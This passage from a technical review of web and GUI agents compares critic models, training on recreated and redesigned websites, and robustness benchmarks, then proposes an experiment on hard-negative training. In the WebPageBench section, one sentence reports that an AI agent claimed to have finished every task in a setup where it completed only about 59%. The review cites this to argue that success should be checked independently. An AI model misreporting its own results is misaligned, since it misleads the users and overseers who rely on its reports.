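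The change from training to testing was bigger for BBCritic, which was trained only on phone tasks. Sun and colleagues also tested it on ScreenSpot-v2, where it again chose among eight clicks proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the share of correct clicks.

| Screenshots and targets | Qwen2.5-VL alone | With BBCritic 3B | With BBCritic 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 89.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
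| Phone, icons | 68.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Desktop, text | 80.9% | 85.0% | 88.1% |
| Desktop, icons | 41.4% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| Web, text | 70.0% | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Web, icons | 50.7% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Average | 66.8% | 76.8% | 81.0% |

The gains were largest on web pages, although the critic had never trained on one. The clicking model made more mistakes there, but the larger critic also removed a larger share of them, about 65% on web text and 53% on web icons, compared with 48% and 26% on phones.

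The critic also helped on Multimodal Mind2Web. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) introduced this cleaned version of the benchmark, which pairs each page's code with a checked screenshot. The phone-trained critic raised the score from 57.5% to 61.9%, and including website data in its training raised it to 64.8%, so phone data alone produced 4.4 points of the 7.3-point gain. Sun and colleagues don't report results separately for familiar and new sites, but every website was new to the phone-trained critic.

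These results show that a critic can transfer between platforms, but not that hard negatives are the reason. The experiments that removed one training stage or changed the source of negatives used only phone data. The critic also started from Qwen2.5-VL, which could already read web pages to some extent. The published comparison doesn't include a simple vote among the eight clicks. ConClick also improved on benchmarks outside its training data, but its scores on web screenshots fell slightly.

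### Live websites

Unlike saved pages, live websites have pop-ups and changing content, and a wrong click can take the agent to the wrong page. Errors also add up. A model that gets 58.2% of steps right, as Triton does in new domains, would finish a six-step task only about 4% of the time if its errors were independent and it couldn't recover from them. But on a live site, an agent can correct a mistake or reach the goal by a route that isn't in the recording.

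No published result shows how hard-negative training affects an agent on live websites. Peng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested their models on saved pages, and Zhang and colleagues tested ConClick on screenshots. BBCritic's live test used Android apps.

Other kinds of training carry over to live sites. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) trained an agent with GRPO on whole tasks in synthetic websites and tested it on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on more than 100 real sites. The share of completed tasks rose from 23.0% to 25.3% with 200 training tasks, 27.3% with 400 and 28.7% with 600. Scores varied by only about one point between runs, so the total gain is unlikely to be noise. Training on 600 tasks from websites generated by Claude Code brought little improvement or made results worse. The quality of synthetic sites evidently matters, and training on Triton's synthetic pages has not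 been tested on live sites.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) trained agents on copies of real websites and kept the test fair by leaving out every site that appeared in it. The paper also dropped tasks on sites that block web agents, which left 220 of the 300 tasks.

*WebHarbor* (2026) also uses recreated sites and reports larger gains. After reinforcement learning, its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8% on live-web tests, 22.2 points more than the fine-tuned model it started from and 5.2 points more than a similar model trained on live websites. On *WebHarbor*'s own recreated sites, the small model passed about 30% of the tasks under automatic checks, while GPT-6 Astra passed more than 95%. Results for GPT-4.5 or Claude 4.5 are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current agents handle an unfamiliar site.

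None of these three studies attributes its gains to hard negatives. Their agents learned from whether they completed a task, so they may have improved at planning or recovering from errors as well as at choosing elements.

### Why a new website is a weak test of the shortcut

Moving to a new website changes the content, wording and layout at once. Suppose a model goes from the flight page to a hotel site where the buttons read "See rooms", the hotels appear in a grid, and each button's label includes the hotel's name. Its accuracy could fall because of the unfamiliar wording or the grid, even if no shortcut is involved. It could also rise because the labels are now unique, so the model no longer has to connect a button to its card.

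A shortcut can also work just as well on the new site. For the model in the earlier test protocol, which used the shortcut 15% of the time, accuracy depends on how often the target comes first:

```
accuracy = 77% + 15% × share of pages with the target first
```

The unchanged model scores the same on a new site if the share is the same as on the old one, although it uses the shortcut as often as before. If the share rises from 60% to 90%, its accuracy rises from 86% to 90.5%.

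The first case may be common in Mind2Web, because people recorded the clicks on both the training and test sites. If they tended to choose results near the top on both, clicking the first match would keep working on the new sites. Many steps, such as typing a city into the only search box, also have no look-alikes. A model can improve on those steps and raise its overall score without getting better at telling identical buttons apart.

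Researchers could learn more from the existing tests by looking only at steps where another element has the same label as the target. As in the earlier protocol, they could measure the gap in accuracy between targets that are the first match and targets that come later, separately for familiar and new sites. If hard negatives had weakened the shortcut in a way that carries over to new sites, the gap would shrink on both. The comparison would still mix pages with different content, and only tests that hold the content fixed can avoid this.

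## Whether the gains hold when a page is redesigned

Suppose the flight site replaces its column of cards with a grid and moves the airline's name below the price, but keeps the same flights. If an agent told to select the ten o'clock United flight chose correctly before the redesign and wrongly after it, new content can't be the reason. A redesign is therefore a stronger test than a new website, as long as the instruction and the check for success also stay fixed.

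Some redesigns make a task harder for everyone, so testing agents on redesigned pages requires a human baseline. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) changes websites to block the usual route to a goal but leaves another that a competent user can find. On 140 tasks, people's pass rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and by 5.7 points when they repeated the task. An agent that loses ten points after such a change may therefore be no more brittle than a person.

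### Six versions of the same site

*TimeWarp* has three practice sites (a wiki, a news site and a shop), each in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 follow web design from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a minimal interface. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, but the route to a goal can change. The oldest wiki has its search box at the bottom of the page, the newest news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the modern shop shows pop-up advertisements.

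People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version, but the rates match exactly partly because people tried only the harder tasks in all six versions. Untrained agents' completion rates varied more, especially when they worked from images. Depending on the version, Qwen3-VL 8B completed between 19% and 28% of tasks when it read the accessibility tree, and between 3% and 21% when it used a screenshot with numbered boxes.

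A click recorded in one version is usually useless in another, so to get training data for all six, people refined one written plan per goal and GPT-5 carried it out in each version. This produced 757 successful recordings, or about 126 per version. Small language models then learned to reproduce GPT-5's whole reply at each step, including its reasoning, plan, notes and action. The table shows the share of test tasks that Qwen-3 4B completed after training on different versions.

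| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on one version improved results on that version by only about a point and worsened them on most others. The model trained on version 1 did worse with each later design up to version 5, where it completed about half as many tasks as the untrained model. Training on five versions improved results on every version, including version 6, which the model had never seen.

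How much of the gain carried over depends on the model. The next table compares the average gain on the five training versions with the gain on version 6, in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on versions 1 to 5 | Gain on version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | +11.4 | +6.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | +3.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +25.7 | +25.4 |

Llama kept nearly all of its gain, but it started from less than 1%, and much of what it learned may have been basic browser use. Qwen-3 4B kept about three-fifths of its gain. The thinking model did slightly worse on the unseen version after training than before. Each version has only 103 test goals, so differences of a few points could be noise.

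#### Were the extra versions the cause?

A mathematical argument in *TimeWarp* gives a reason to expect more versions to help. If the training versions are a random sample of possible designs, then with high probability the loss on a new version exceeds the training loss by no more than:

```
B × √(c / (2kM)) + B × √(c / (2k))
```

Here k is the number of versions, M is the number of examples from each, B is the largest possible loss, and c depends on the number of possible models and the required confidence. Adding examples from one version shrinks only the first term. Going from one version to five shrinks the second term by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But B and c are too large in practice for the formula to predict a score, and real redesigns aren't random samples.

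The experiment doesn't isolate the effect either, because the model trained on five versions also had about five times as many recordings. In another test, adding versions didn't help by itself. When Qwen-3 4B learned only GPT-5's actions, without the reasoning, plans and notes, it completed 19.5% of tasks after training on version 6 alone and 18.5% after training on all six versions. The untrained model completed 20.4%. When Qwen-3 4B trained on the full replies from all six versions, it completed 37.7%.

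Version 6 is also an easy test of whether an agent can avoid distractors. Its shop pages average only 4.4 operable elements, compared with 21 to 35 in the other versions, so there are few wrong elements to click. Because the scores are for whole tasks, a failure could come from a poor search query or a forgotten fact as easily as from a wrong click.

### Changing one control at a time

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes much smaller changes. Its six Russian-language practice sites have 65 original tasks, 25 of which also come in altered versions, 87 in all. For instance, one version may require clicking a hotel's arrival date in a pop-up calendar, while another requires typing it. The site records what the user has selected, so the same success check works for both.

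In 82 of the 87 variants, only one setting differs from the original. Twelve of those merely switch the page to dark colours, which leaves 70 that change a single control. The remaining five change three controls together. For each type of change, the proposed measure is:

```
sensitivity gap = success on the originals − success on their variants
```

The benchmark's published results don't separate originals from variants, so they don't yet show whether the gains hold when a page is redesigned. The best overall score, 82.2%, came from Gemini 3.8 Flash running in an agent program called OpenManus. Anyone who separates the results should compare each variant with its own original. Eight hotel tasks produce 37 of the variants, so a plain average over all variants would give hotels far more weight than a plain average over the originals.

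A redesign test that compares two training methods also needs to run both in the same agent program and check success without relying on the agent's own report. In published scores, GPT-5.6 Luna completed between 59.2% and 79.6% of the tasks, depending only on which agent program it ran in. In the program where it scored lowest, it reported that it had finished every task.

None of the settings changes the order of search results, so a model that clicks the first match could score the same on an original and its variant.

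### New appearance or new page code

A redesign that changes only a page's style may barely affect an agent that reads the page's code. Gao (2026) tested this in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, without training any model. When the code structure stayed the same, agents that read it completed 99.5% of tasks across sixteen visual themes, the same as with the browser's standard controls. Agents working from marked screenshots completed 92%, compared with 94% with the standard controls. The tasks were easy, so any differences would be hard to detect from these scores.

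Changing the code had a much larger effect. Gao built sixty interface components, such as menus and date pickers, in standard HTML and in eight popular component libraries. Agents succeeded 91% of the time with the standard HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. Some libraries add a menu's options to the page only after the menu opens, or don't mark a control's role or current state clearly in the code. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the roles and labels raised success from 43% to 67%. Exposing the available choices and state as well raised it to 90%.

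On the flight page, a redesign might replace each `<button>` with a plain `<div>` that responds to clicks. A program that numbers only standard controls would then leave every "Select" button out of the model's input. A redesign test, like a training log, should therefore record whether the model's input still includes the target.

### Training on altered pages

The GUI-Perturbed benchmark showed models clicking where a target had been before the page zoomed out. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages to see whether this would make it less sensitive to such changes.

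They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix W, the layer uses:

```
W + B × A
```

B has only r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has 4,000 × 8 + 8 × 4,000 = 64,000, or 0.4% as many. This correction can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions, whatever the input. The experiments used rank 8 and trained about three million weights, or 0.042% of the model's total.

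Wang and colleagues altered pages from Mind2Web's training set to make three sets of 6,500 examples. One had new styles and shuffled buttons, one had smaller text or a 70% zoom, and one had all three kinds of change. A larger set of about 25,000 examples had eight versions of the pages, five of them restyled and one unaltered. For comparison, they took 25,000 ordinary examples from five existing collections.

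The table shows the share of correct clicks, averaged over direct and relational instructions and over runs with and without written reasoning. The figures for altered pages are calculated from the accuracy on unaltered pages and the reported numbers of changed results, so they may be off by 0.1.

| Training data | Unaltered pages | New style | 70% zoom | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 61.4% | 57.8% | 63.8% |
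| 6,500, new style | 63.1% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
| 6,500, smaller text and zoom | 63.1% | 60.9% | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| 6,500, all changes | 63.1% | 61.0% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| 25,000, all changes, one pass | 62.9% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
| 25,000, all changes, three passes | 61.4% | 58.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 25,000 ordinary, one pass | 62.9% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 61.4% |

No training set improved average accuracy on any kind of page, but most of the losses are tiny. On unaltered pages, a difference of 0.2 points is three answers out of 1,560, and two evaluations of the untrained model differed by 0.3 points. The two exceptions are that accuracy with smaller text fell by about two points after every kind of training, and that three passes through the large set lowered accuracy on all the pages.

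Repetition is a more likely cause of the larger drop in the three-pass run than the number of examples, though Wang and colleagues conclude that more data made the model worse. That run combined more data with more repetition. After a single pass, the model trained on 25,000 altered examples was only 0.2 points below those trained on 6,500.

#### Did the model learn the alterations?

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the small correction fitting artefacts of the altered pages, such as their unusual styles, instead of learning to ignore them. They also suggest that the model forgot some of what it knew. They report that training on altered data caused larger drops on the kinds of change it contained, whereas training on ordinary data lowered accuracy more evenly.

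The averages in the table give this explanation little support. After one pass, the models trained on altered pages and those trained on ordinary pages score within about 0.1 points of each other in every column. Accuracy with smaller text fell as much after training on ordinary pages as after training on pages with shrunken text. A general side effect of fine-tuning would explain that drop better than fitting the alterations would. The three-pass run might fit the artefact explanation better, but there is no run with three passes of ordinary data to compare it with.

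The experiment provides even less evidence about hard negatives, because it used ordinary supervised fine-tuning without distractors and its test pages have no duplicate targets. The result also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues say that training may still fix these weaknesses.

### Why the training results differ

Training on several versions helped most of the models in *TimeWarp*, while training on several kinds of altered page didn't help in *GUI-Perturbed*. One plausible reason is the share of weights trained. *TimeWarp* updated all the weights in its main experiments. When it used LoRA instead, at ranks 4, 8 and 16, the models did much worse and often stopped early with wrong answers.

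But full fine-tuning was not enough either, since Qwen-3 4B gained nothing when it was trained only on the actions. The training answers in GUI-Perturbed were click coordinates, which are closer to those bare actions than to GPT-5's full replies. The reasoning and plans in those replies may teach a model why an element is right, in words that still apply after a redesign. They also teach it to search, remember and plan, which would raise task scores even if its clicks didn't improve.

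The starting models also differ. UI-TARS-1.5 already got about 91% of direct instructions right on unaltered pages, and the published recipe for the UI-TARS family includes 18.4 million interface elements, to which another 25,000 examples add about 0.1%. A model that has seen only one layout has much more to learn. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a 95-million-parameter model had learned to mark moving dots in a single program layout. Fine-tuning it on eight layouts raised its accuracy on three unseen ones from 7.5% to 26.6%, the same as on the eight. The unseen layouts were mild redesigns that recombined familiar parts, such as a light theme with a panel on the left. Even so, simple imitation of varied layouts can work when the model has previously learned only one.

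UI-TARS-1.5-7B can still improve with a different training method. *InfiniteWeb* trained this same model with GRPO on 600 tasks, and the model improved on live websites and in most application categories of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. These weren't redesign tests, but the gains make the training method a more likely cause of the GUI-Perturbed result than the model. A direct check would be to repeat the GUI-Perturbed experiment on the same pages, first with full fine-tuning and then with a reward for correct clicks.

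### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same model with and without hard negatives and then tested both versions on redesigned pages. Zhang and colleagues trained against observed distractors but didn't test on redesigns. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) comes closest. It trained agents on pages generated by a language model, then shuffled the layouts of two practice environments while keeping their content and solutions. Performance changed least for the agent whose training pages were generated without reference to those environments. The study didn't vary the hard negatives.

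The missing experiment could use generated pages in an old and a new design, each page with five cards and five identical buttons. The new design would change the layout, style and code nesting but keep the facts on each card. Models would train only on the old design and be tested on new content in both.

#### Training conditions

The experiment needs three kinds of training, all starting from the same model:

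- supervised fine-tuning alone, continued for as many updates as the other two
- preference training with a random wrong element from the page as the negative
- preference training with the same button in another card as the negative

Each kind would run once with skewed data, where the target is the first card in 60% of examples, and once with whole cards rotated so that the target appears equally often in every position, for six conditions in total. The skewed data would reward the shortcut, and comparing random and hard negatives on the same data would isolate the effect of the choice of negative. The rotated data would show whether balancing the positions is enough without hard negatives.

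All the weights should be trainable, because the use of LoRA leaves doubt about the GUI-Perturbed result. Three training runs per condition, or 18 trained models in total, would show how much the results vary by chance.

#### What to measure

Each test page would follow the earlier rotation protocol, with 25 trials in each design. The main measure is that protocol's difference in accuracy between first and later targets, here called the position gap. The benefit of hard negatives is the amount by which they shrink this gap:

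```
benefit  = position gap with random negatives − position gap with hard negatives
retained = benefit on the new design / benefit on the old design
```

#### How many pages

Suppose hard negatives cut the position gap from 15 to 5 points on the old design, a benefit of 10 points. The number of pages needed depends on how much the benefit varies from page to page. With a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess to replace with the result of a pilot study, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level gives:

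```
pages = (2.8 × 30 / 10)² ≈ 71
```

Showing that a benefit exists is easier than showing that it survives a redesign. A reasonable standard for transfer is that at least half of it remains. If the whole benefit really does carry over, the test has to distinguish 10 points on the new design from half of 10, a difference of only 5. The uncertainty is also larger, because both designs contribute to it. If their errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 30 × √1.25, or about 33.5 points:

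```
pages = (2.8 × 33.5 / 5)² ≈ 352
```

With 360 pages, two designs of each page and 25 trials of each design, each model would make 18,000 clicks. The 18 models would make 324,000 in total, about twice as many as Zhang and colleagues collected for their error analysis. This is manageable because each trial is a single click on a saved page. The pages should differ in design as well as content, since 360 copies of one template would test only one redesign.

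#### What would count as transfer

The next table gives some possible results for the skewed data. Each cell shows the position gap with random negatives, then with hard negatives.

| Old design | New design | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 → 5 | 15 → 6 | The benefit transfers |
| 15 → 5 | 15 → 14 | The model learned to avoid the shortcut only in the old layout |
| 15 → 14 | 15 → 14 | Hard negatives barely affect the shortcut |
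| 15 → 5 | 15 → −8 | The model now avoids the first button on the new design |

The benefit would count as transfer only if it were clear on the old design and the whole margin of error for the share retained after the redesign lay above one half. The accuracy gap between targets placed first and those further down the page should also shrink because accuracy rises for the later targets. The gap would shrink too if the model got worse at choosing the first card, so accuracy with the target first should fall by no more than a point or two.

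Agents that read page code and agents that read screenshots need separate results, since Gao's tests suggest that they respond to different parts of a redesign. A third design with new styling and the old code would help explain a failure. If a screenshot agent also fails on it, the change in appearance is enough to bring the shortcut back. A few people should also try the new pages to confirm that people can still tell which "Select" button belongs to United.
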